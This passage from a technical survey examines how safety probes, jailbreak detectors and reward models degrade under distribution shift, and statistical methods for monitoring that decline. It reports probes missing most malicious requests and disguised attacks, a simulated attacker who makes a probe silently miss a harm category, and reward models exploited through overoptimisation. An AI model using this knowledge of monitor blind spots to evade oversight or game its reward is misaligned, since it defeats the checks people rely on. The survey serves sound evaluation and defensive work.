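The test was probably easier than real traffic. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test examples, and McKenzie and colleagues removed the ones it marked as ambiguous. They also used four of the six test sources during development, so only two were entirely new. On one of those, the mental-health posts, the probes did worse than almost every language-model classifier.

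Distance from the training data was a poor guide to how much performance dropped. McKenzie and colleagues measured the KL divergence between word frequencies in each test set and in the training set. It ranged from 0.82 to 2.50 nats, compared with 0.02 for new synthetic examples. AUROC was 0.90 on the nearest set, Aya Redteaming, but 0.95 on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which was farther away at 1.77 nats. Aya's labels were the least reliable, which may explain part of its lower score.

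Those distances are too large for the KL bounds to be useful. An Aya prompt averages about 23 tokens, so if words were independent, the KL between whole prompts would be about 19 nats. Above 4.6 nats, the bound no longer limits how far a 1% false-positive rate can rise. The probe still ranked Aya's prompts fairly well.

Taking a maximum over windows worked worse here than averaging over the whole text. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it, whereas a request for a cyberattack may occupy one sentence. The inputs also differed much less in length. Training texts averaged 99 tokens and the longest test set 804, so averaging diluted the signal much less than it would in a million-token prompt. The window design therefore helps with one combination of target and shift, and a deployer who applied it to every probe could make some worse.

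### Malicious-request probes that failed

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a much larger loss with ordinary short prompts. They trained probes on seven open models to separate benign instructions in Alpaca from malicious requests in one of two public collections. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new examples from the same sources, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the malicious requests in two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench.

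False positives also increased. The probes flagged 5% to 21% of the benign prompts in Dolly. In the worst case, a probe on Gemma 3 27B flagged 10.2% of Dolly prompts, none of HarmBench and 1.2% of AdvBench. To catch even one HarmBench prompt, a deployer would have had to loosen the threshold and flag more than a tenth of Dolly.

Wang and colleagues then tested what the probes had learned. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the original sources, so the task didn't require understanding harm. They used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of malicious requests with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. After GPT-4o reworded the prompts, the probes flagged 0% to 17%.

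Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned typical phrasings. The rewording test is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the same probes also classified most unfamiliar malicious requests as benign, so they may simply treat unfamiliar wording as benign. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding prompts, which is better evidence that they rely on trigger words.

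When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was malicious, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of prompts in both the benign and the malicious collections. The probes had failed to find or use information that the models could apply when asked.

The training data probably explain much of the contrast with the high-stakes probes. Wang and colleagues took benign and malicious prompts from different collections, so any difference in style between the collections could separate the classes. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write their examples in matched pairs of similar length and tone, and removed examples dominated by telltale words. These precautions helped, but their probe still rated a question about leaving through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, and changed its rating when they deleted the word "emergency".

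The two studies also used different tokens. Wang and colleagues' probes used only the last token, and last-token probes also did poorly in McKenzie and colleagues' comparison. Changing the layer or the type of classifier did not fix the malicious-request probes. Nobody has trained the same probe on both kinds of data, so it is unknown how much each difference contributes.

A builder can discover this kind of failure before release by holding out one whole source at a time. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) notes that random splits can overstate the performance of malicious-prompt classifiers compared with this test. More training data may also help. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) found that it narrowed the gap for probes that detect whether an AI agent has encountered malicious instructions in material it reads.

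### Ten months of changing attacks

These tests compare one collection with another, but a deployer also needs to know how quickly a detector's performance declines. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 19,650 benign prompts and about 3,900 jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's safety training) dated from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the first month's data to detect jailbreaks, then compared a frozen copy with one they retrained every week.

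At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the frozen detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks over the remaining months, while the retrained one missed 0.3%. The frozen detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, so an average over the whole period understates its miss rate at the end.

The weekly retraining needed no new human labels. Piet and colleagues used each week's detector to label the next week's prompts, then added those prompts to the training data. This worked as well as retraining on correct labels, because the attacks changed slowly enough for the detector to label most of them correctly. The method was less reliable when it started with only one week of human-labelled data. In that case, monthly retraining missed 4.4% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, almost the same as the 4.5% missed without retraining.

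These rates may not match those on live traffic. Piet and colleagues simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by sampling from 76 templates according to their popularity on a website. The same templates recur from week to week, so retraining helps more than it would if every attack were new. The false-positive rate is also imprecise, since 0.1% of the benign prompts is only about 20 prompts. Because the comparison holds that rate fixed, it measures the loss of detection but not how far a threshold set in the first month would have drifted.

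### Foreseen and unforeseen shifts

A shift in input length is unusually easy to handle. A builder can foresee it, measure it without labels by counting tokens, and reproduce it by adding benign text to labeled prompts. The effect of length on the score is also clear, which is why Kramár and colleagues could correct for it in the probe's design.

A detector can fail on a shift its developers foresaw. Kramár and colleagues also expected conversations in which harmful intent becomes clear only over several turns, and included a few in training. The window probe still missed 26% of them, compared with 8.6% of short attacks. Using the highest single-token score instead cut those misses to 2.7% but flagged 70% of benign security conversations. Unlike padding, extra turns can change what a request means, so a simple change to how the probe combines its scores may not be enough.

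Disguised attacks are harder to prepare for because the builder doesn't know which features will change. When Kramár and colleagues used a language model to disguise harmful requests, the window probe missed 42% of them. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 labelled examples from the new source noticeably improved their probes. But a deployer can collect these only after the new inputs arrive and someone recognises them.

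Retraining a detector on its own labels doesn't solve that problem, because any new attack it misses enters the next training set as a benign example. Piet and colleagues tested their retrained detector on two kinds of automatically generated attack absent from their data, and it caught 9% of the first kind and 12% of the second. A separate monitor that checked whether a suspicious prompt could make a model produce harmful answers caught 40% of the first and 59% of the second. The monitor needed no training examples of the new attacks, but it missed more jailbreaks in the original data than the retrained detector.

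## Reward models as the policy moves away from its reference

With a reward model, the drift comes from training on the detector's own score, because the developer trains the reference policy (the model that wrote the answers used to fit the reward model) to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, training makes that kind more common. In most of the earlier cases, the drift had nothing to do with the detector's score. For example, a developer who quantizes a model does not choose that change for its effect on a probe.

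A reward model also differs from an alarm in having no threshold, because only differences between its scores matter. Developers usually fit the scores R so that 1/(1 + exp(R(b) − R(a))) matches the chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b. Adding 1 to every score, which multiplied false alarms by nine in the worked example, doesn't change which answers training favours. The result of training depends on whether the highest-scoring answers are really the best, and the reference policy produces few such answers for the reward model to learn from.

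Developers measure how far the policy has moved by the KL divergence of its answers from the reference policy's. Many also subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy close to the reference.

### Gold and proxy scores

Measuring the damage with human judges would take many ratings at many distances from the reference policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised answers for the proxy's score and checked the gold score of the result.

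They optimised using best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n selection draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model's weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights step by step to raise the proxy score.

One of their prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a much higher proxy score, but its gold score was −0.34. Results on a single prompt are noisy, however, and the gold model is only a stand-in for human judgment. It gave the best of 30,000 answers, which described a pothole, a score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

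Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises and then falls. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let the gold score be 0 at the reference. The fitted formulas are:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). (α/(2β) is the distance at which the maximum occurs, although one caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd.

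For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gold score of 1.25. The gain falls to zero at d = 5, or 25 nats. Best-of-n always loses its whole gain at four times the KL of the peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the reference, because its slope there is infinite, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

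"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, then used it to accurately predict the gold scores up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. This is a real forecast in the sense used earlier, but a developer needs gold scores at several distances to fit α and β, and outside a simulation those scores have to come from people.

### The distance of best-of-n selection

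Best-of-n has no new weights from which to compute a KL, so researchers use a formula. Rank all the reference policy's possible answers by proxy score and let u be the share that rank below a given answer. For a random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is nuⁿ⁻¹, so the KL is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for the best answer is −1/n, which gives:

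KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats, and d is about 1.35.

The derivation assumes that no two of the n answers are the same. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad, the best of 16 is almost always the good one. The true KL is then about log 2, or 0.69 nats, and never exceeds that for any n.

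The formula is nearly exact if every answer is rare. When no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and δ of one in 100,000, that is less than 0.005 nats. Long answers usually meet this condition, but a one-word reply to a riddle may not. A safety limit based on the formula remains valid for short answers, because the formula overestimates the policy's distance from the reference.

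### What changes the coefficients

Larger reward models degraded less as the policy moved away from its reference. With the policy and the amount of data fixed, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, so larger reward models had a higher peak, further from the reference. For best-of-n, α also changed smoothly with size. Someone who has fitted α and β for several small reward models can therefore estimate the peak for a larger one.

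The amount of training data had a less regular effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. More data helped beyond that point, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula relating the coefficients to the amount of data.

Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the only two sizes tested, peaked at almost the same KL. The larger one gained less because it started from better answers.

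Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a KL limit found for one method doesn't carry over to the other. Adding an explicit KL penalty didn't change the gold score at a given KL, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Whether KL limits the damage

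The fitted curve describes typical damage and sets no ceiling, and the general KL bounds from earlier say little at 6 nats.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a better bound for the case where the true reward of the reference policy's answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. It uses a standard inequality to show that a policy within K nats of the reference can raise its average true reward by at most σ√(2K). Reversing the sign of the reward gives the same limit on a loss. KL therefore limits the damage, but the limit still allows large losses. At 1.84 nats, the average answer could fall by 1.9 standard deviations, to about the 3rd percentile of the reference policy's answers. At 6.25 nats, it could fall to the level of the worst one in 5,000.

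The limit also depends on the normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the proxy reward into the true reward plus an error. They proved that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL. If the true reward is light-tailed, these policies are no better than the reference.

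Their construction makes very rare, high-error answers more common. Suppose the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. The reference policy then produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion answers. A new policy produces such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference. Errors above 1,000 average 1,500, so the average proxy reward rises by about 15, while the new policy's KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.15 nats.

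The KL divergence needed for this gain can be arbitrarily small. If the new policy instead produces errors above a million in one of every 100,000 answers, the proxy reward again rises by about 15, but the KL is only 0.0003 nats. The other answers are as good as before, so the true reward hardly changes. With a light tail, where the error exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ, producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of answers raises the proxy reward by about 10 and requires a KL of about 10 nats.

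This shows that a high proxy reward at a small KL is not necessarily evidence of improvement. It does not show that true reward can fall far at a small KL. Kwa and colleagues' own results imply that a light-tailed true reward stays close to its reference level when the KL is small.

Existing reward models don't seem to have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from Llama 2 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found a roughly normal distribution. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The highest-scoring sequence was only 1.9 above the average, and it was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the reference model, while raising the average reward by about 0.02. The results for Starling's scores on random tokens were less clear. The tests covered two reward models, and light-tailed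 scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

Light tails alone don't guarantee improvement. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the gold scores eventually fell. They point out that independent, normally distributed noise would waste a fixed share of the optimisation but never reverse the gains. They think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

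### The chi-squared guarantee

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, drop the independence assumption and use chi-squared divergence in place of KL. They require only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r over the reference policy's answers. Let G be the policy's gain in true reward over the reference and g its gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference. Their bound is:

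G ≥ (g − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

To prove this, we standardise both rewards and write the proxy as r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. The policy can raise the average remainder by at most √χ², by the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument we used to limit false-positive rates. Subtracting the remainder's largest possible contribution from g gives a lower limit on rG.

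The bound requires that both rewards have finite variance and that the policy never produce an answer the reference could not. The true reward of each answer must also stay the same, so the bound fails if people change their minds about what they want. For an agent that acts over many steps, the divergence has to cover all the situations the agent reaches, because small changes in each action can lead to very different situations.

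This bound needs no labels for the new answers, unlike the bounds that contain λ. A developer can estimate r from the reference policy's labelled answers before training starts, and can measure g and χ² without labels. In practice χ² is hard to estimate, because a few answers that have become far more likely can dominate it.

That sensitivity also lets χ² detect the heavy-tailed policies. In the example with errors above 1,000, KL is 0.15 nats but χ² is about 100,000. For errors above a million, KL falls to 0.0003 nats while χ² rises to 100 million.

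For best-of-n, we can calculate when the guarantee implies any improvement. If every answer is distinct, the density nuⁿ⁻¹ gives χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The table assumes normally distributed proxy scores, and its last column gives the correlation above which the lower limit on G is positive.

| n | KL, nats | χ² | Proxy gain, standard deviations | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 1.03 | 0.42 |
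| 16 | 1.84 | 7.3 | 1.77 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 49 | 2.51 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 | 3.24 | 0.99 |

The guarantee is useful when n is small. By n = 1,000, it requires an almost perfect reward model, although the real gain may still be large. If the two rewards were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, the best of 1,000 samples would gain 2.6 standard deviations of true reward, while the bound would allow a loss of almost 13.

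Laidlaw and colleagues also tried chi-squared divergence as a penalty in training. With a larger reward model as the true reward, the reference policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is small compared with the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also picked the best strength for each penalty using the true reward, which a developer could not do.

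### Whether the law still fits

Many later experiments have also shown the gold score rising and then falling. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods such as DPO that need no separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted win rates judged by GPT-4 with half the error of a quadratic function of KL divergence.

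*Rubric Dropout* (2026) computed rewards from checklists of what a good answer should contain. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell slightly to an average of 28.2% over the last 200 steps, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) delayed the decline by using several excellent and varied answers to refine such checklists, which corrected errors among the highest scores.

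Aouad and colleagues supplied the missing relationship between peak gold score and training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reached with best-of-n, for n up to 8,192. This peak grew linearly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and the fit explained 95% to 99% of the variation.

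Their theory explains why. With M comparisons, the achievable gain is limited by roughly the smaller of K and log M, so moving the policy further than about log M nats brings no benefit. Tenfold more data extends the useful distance by only 1.2 to 2.3 nats, depending on which of their bounds is closer to the truth. The exact form is less certain than the fit suggests, because for the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as √log M, and slightly better with noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and did not refit the curve that describes the decline.

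A reward model's accuracy on fixed data does not always predict how well it trains a changing policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with language models that judge pairs of stories. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold judge on a fixed set of human stories, but the judges that answered immediately trained the better policy in seven of eight settings. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

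Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak, losing 130 Elo points on average, compared with 60 for policies trained with quick judges. The largest policy peaked at step 130, a policy half its size at about step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of training. This may not conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly matters, because they measured the peak in KL divergence, while Raychev and colleagues measured it in training steps.

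The gold judge was a quick judge from the same model family, so it may have favoured the quick judges. When a different model compared the policies' stories, it chose those from the quick judges in only 42 of 80 cases. Raychev and colleagues do not propose a KL law or a safe KL limit, partly because their stored KL values had been smoothed. The weakest regularisation they tried gave the highest gold ratings, so their runs do not support a strict KL limit.

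### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

Most of these studies infer a reward model's accuracy from the quality of the policy it trains. Fewer measure accuracy directly, and those that do suggest that a reward model's accuracy on other models' answers is a poor guide to how well it will train a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that reward models trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation when they were accurate on a public collection of other models' answers but inaccurate on the policy's own answers.

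*RewardBench 2* (2025) found a similar mismatch between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the policy trained with it. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies if they came from the same model family as the policy and had been trained on similar prompts. When either condition failed, the policies were significantly worse, even with top-scoring reward models.

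A reward model's accuracy doesn't always decline as the policy trains. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge's estimated probability that an answer is correct as the reward, and checked it against an answer key for all 25,600 answers that the policy produced in each training run. The average calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a conventional judge built on the same model. The gap between the reward and the truth stayed flat throughout training, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. However, the questions had definite answers, and the policy had only 1.7 billion parameters. A judge of essays or advice may have more errors that the policy could learn to exploit.

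### Refitting along the way

Since the errors grow with distance from the reference, a developer can limit them by refitting the reward model on the current policy's answers and continuing from there. Under Gao and colleagues' law, splitting a distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score, if α and β stay the same and the distances add up. Each extra stage helps less than the one before. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated refitting and found that over-optimisation shrank with each round, but that the improvement levelled off after about three rounds and over-optimisation never disappeared.

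Collecting new human labels for every round is expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reuses the old labels instead. It weights each labelled pair by how much more likely the current policy is to produce those two answers than the reference policy was, and refits the reward model. For summaries by a 1-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a gold model.

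The weighting may explain only part of the improvement. Raw weights vary so much that Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which left a pair that had become a billion times less likely with about 98% of its weight. They also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain came from letting the policy move further from the original reference.

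## Tests for whether degradation is bounded and predictable

The losses in the six cases came from changes that researchers had already tried. A deployer needs to know how the next change will affect the detector, and can either count errors again after it happens or try to forecast them. Stronger claims about those errors require more assumptions.

### Counting errors again

A deployer can re-measure a detector's error rate by running stored prompts through the changed system and counting the errors. This supports the weakest claim, that the detector now has a certain error rate on items like those in the test. If 10 of 1,000 benign items raise an alarm, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the rate was 1% before the change, that interval rules out a doubling but not a rise to 1.5%.

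If a detector's true miss rate is m, the chance that it misses none of n harmful items is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. A detector that catches all of 300 harmful items therefore has a miss rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence. If it misses one, the limit rises to 1.6%.

Most of the detectors in the earlier cases miss far more than that. If one catches 225 of 300 harmful items, its detection rate is 75%, give or take 4.9 points. The difference between two such samples, one from before an update and one from after, has a margin of 6.9 points. After a model shift, the deployer can get a smaller margin by running the same 300 prompts through both versions. Suppose the detector misses 12 prompts it used to catch and catches 2 it used to miss. The detection rate has fallen by 3.3 points, with a margin of 2.4, because prompts whose verdict stayed the same add almost no noise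 to the comparison.

### Why missed harm costs more to measure

Harmful items are rare, and the detector can't help find the ones it misses. In the worked example, with one harmful item in 1,000 and 75% detection, about one unflagged item in 4,000 is harmful. Collecting 300 harmful items from random traffic would require labelling about 300,000 items.

A deployer can store labelled harmful prompts instead, though these will resemble current attacks less over time. Even a small store is useful. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls a model update and wants the probe to miss one category of harm. The attack succeeded for one of three categories, in three of five training runs, without triggering the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check. A test on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category caught every such case. However, they designed this test after seeing the attacks, and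 no attack tried to evade it.

### Alarm rates at locked thresholds

A threshold that flags 1% of a benign sample may flag more than 1% of the population the sample came from. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) therefore chose thresholds that give 95% confidence of staying within the target false-positive rate. Gao sorted m benign scores from highest to lowest and set the threshold at the r-th highest score. If the scores are independent and have no ties, the share of future benign scores above that threshold follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, however the scores themselves are distributed. Gao used the largest r for which the 95th percentile of this Beta distribution is within the target.

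Even the strictest choice, r = 1, requires m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − target), the same formula as in the no-miss calculation. A 10% target requires at least 29 benign items, a 5% target 59, and a 1% target 299. With 1,000 benign items and a 1% target, the extra confidence also requires setting the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth, which lowers detection in the worked example from 75% to about 66%.

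Gao fixed such thresholds and applied them to new tasks. In one experiment, a Qwen2.5-7B agent read material containing planted instructions, and the probe predicted whether the agent would carry them out. The calibration data gave 95% confidence that the probe's false-alarm rate was at most 8.9%. On the new tasks, the probe's rate was 18.7% (14 of 75 cases), and a detector that combined the probe with the visible text had a rate of 20.0%. Chance alone would produce 14 or more false alarms about 0.2% of the time, so the new tasks probably came from a different population than the calibration data.

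Each of these cases covered ten attempts at the same task, and a false alarm on any attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case. If every attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, ten attempts have about a 40% chance of at least one. A company whose reviewers handle whole tasks should therefore set its threshold using the false alarm rate per task.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a larger discrepancy for a guardrail based on text similarity. Its threshold raised no alarms on 192 calibration items, so the false-positive rate should be below about 1.5%, but that confidence bound accounts only for sampling error, not for a change in the population. On 192 new benign items with different templates and formats, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of another's.

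### Estimating accuracy without labels

When new labels are too expensive, a deployer can try to estimate the error from unlabelled items. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method called average thresholded confidence:

1. Record the classifier's confidence on each labelled reference item, such as the probability it gives to its chosen answer.
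2. Find the confidence t for which the share of items below t equals the classifier's error rate. If the classifier gets 8% of the items wrong, 8% must lie below t.
3. Count the share of new items below t. If it is 13%, the estimated error is 13%.

The method assumes only that the share of items below t still equals the share the classifier gets wrong after the shift; the two sets of items need not be the same. On average, the method's estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points for natural shifts in ImageNet photographs and by 7.1 points for CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. When the new images showed subtypes of objects absent from training, the average error was between 6.6 and 18.3 points.

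CivilComments is the closest of these to a detector's task. The method tends to underestimate the error when a classifier is confidently wrong, as in Sahoo and colleagues' simulated drift.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared the accuracy of many neural networks on old and new data. If each accuracy a is converted to Φ⁻¹(a) and the new-data values are plotted against the old-data values, the networks often lie on a straight line. The share of items on which two networks agree, converted the same way, follows nearly the same line, and measuring agreement needs no labels. A deployer with several classifiers can therefore fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate accuracy on new data from known accuracy on old data.

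For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of a standard image test, the agreement line was:

Φ⁻¹(new) = 0.857 · Φ⁻¹(old) − 0.205

A network with 90% accuracy on the original images would have an estimated 81.4% on the new ones. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 80.6%.

A refined version of the method was off by an average of 0.3 to 3.9 points on eight datasets where the line held, and by about 5 points on two where it did not. The deployer can tell these situations apart without labels by checking whether the agreements lie on a line. However, Baek and colleagues found that agreement and accuracy followed the same line only for neural networks. They followed different lines for linear models such as logistic regression, which is a problem for linear probes.

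Both methods estimate overall accuracy, which depends little on whether a detector catches rare harm. As noted earlier, missing every harmful item may add only 0.1 points to the overall error. Thresholded confidence misestimated accuracy by an average of eight times that much on the ImageNet shifts, where it did best. A balanced sample would solve this problem, but selecting one requires labels.

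### Ceilings and alarms from disagreement

A method with a small average error can still be too optimistic about many individual shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg's method in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* therefore gives an upper bound. As described earlier, it trains a critic to agree with the classifier on old items and disagree with it on new ones. Suppose the classifier gets 5% of old items wrong, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of old items and 22% of new ones. The disagreement discrepancy is 22 − 4 = 18 points, so the error on new items is at most 5 + 18 = 23%, plus a margin for sampling:

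√((n_old + 4n_new) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_old · n_new))

Here δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails because of an unlucky sample. With 1,000 items of each kind and δ = 1%, the margin is 10.7 points. Reducing it to 0.25 points would take about 1.8 million of each.

The table gives Rosenfeld and Garg's results on image benchmarks. The last column shows how often the true error was no higher than the method's figure.

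| Method | Average distance from the true error | True error within the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Disagreement, critic on the classifier's outputs | 15.0 points | 99% |
| Disagreement, critic on all features | 28.1 points | 100% |

Thresholded confidence is better for forecasting degradation, while disagreement gives a better upper bound on it. The table excludes classifiers trained to make old and new data look alike, because that training also hides the disagreement the critic is meant to find. For those classifiers, the third method's bound held in only 75% of shifts.

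The bound also depends on how well the critic is trained. If the critic finds too little disagreement, the bound looks tighter than it should and may be false. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* traces this risk to the training objectives that earlier methods used and proposes another objective.

D3M, short for disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring, raises an alarm without estimating the error. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, start from the fact that many classifiers can fit the reference data about equally well. If they also agree on new data, the deployed classifier is probably still accurate there. The procedure has three steps:

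1. Train the classifier with a Bayesian last layer, which gives a distribution of possible outputs for each item, so that one can sample alternative sets of answers.
2. Draw a batch of held-out reference items, sample many alternatives, and record the largest share of items on which any of them disagrees with the deployed classifier. Repeat this for many batches to learn how much disagreement is normal.
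3. Compute the same maximum for a batch of new items, and raise an alarm if it exceeds, for example, 95% of the reference values.

With batches of 50 new items, D3M detected 99% of damaging shifts in images of cancer tissue, 74% in CIFAR-10.1 and 69% in heart-disease records. Of the seven other methods compared, one reached 83% on CIFAR-10.1 and another reached 98% on the heart records. D3M's averages exclude runs with too many false alarms on reference data, so they may overstate its performance.

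D3M's main advantage is that it does not flag harmless drift. In one hospital dataset, the patient population changed over several years, but a model that predicted death within 14 days stayed about as accurate. D3M did not flag the change, while monitors based on distances between distributions raised many alarms. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures with patients over 85, D3M's detection rate rose with the share of older patients.

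The method assumes that only the inputs have shifted. The ideal version searches all the classifiers that fit the reference data. The method approximates this search by sampling, and Nguyen and colleagues note that some sampled classifiers may not fit the data. The method also can't monitor a language model that classifies by following a prompt, because that model has no Bayesian last layer.

### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

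Any method that estimates accuracy without labels for the new data must fail for some shifts. Garg and colleagues proved that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on new data can be known only if the labelled old data and the unlabelled new data together determine the probability of each label for each new item. If two labellings fit the same unlabelled data, some classifier has a different accuracy under each, and the data can't be used to tell which is correct.

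A deployer can estimate a detector's current error by assuming how the inputs have changed, but different assumptions give different estimates. If only the mix of inputs has changed, the deployer can reweight the old errors by how much more or less common each input has become. If only the shares of harmful and benign items have changed, the deployer can reweight the two classes. Garg and colleagues give an example where the same data fit both assumptions but the two error estimates always differ.

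Suppose the share of traffic that a detector flags rises from 1.07% to 1.81%. Attacks may have grown from 0.1% to 1.1% of traffic, with the detector working as well as before. The same increase could also occur if attacks stayed at 0.1% of traffic and the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 1.74%.

A change in what counts as harmful, such as the new lock-picking policy in the earlier example, cannot be detected from unlabelled data. Finding the new errors requires labels made under the new policy.

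### Tests that run continuously

A deployer who runs an independent test every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A sequential test keeps the total chance at 5% however long it runs. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built one from a series of bets that a model's behaviour has changed:

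1. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1.
2. The old and new models answer the same prompt, and a scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity.
3. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, converts the two ratings into numbers between −½ and ½. The bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1 + φ(old rating) − φ(new rating).
4. The test reports a change if the wealth reaches 20.

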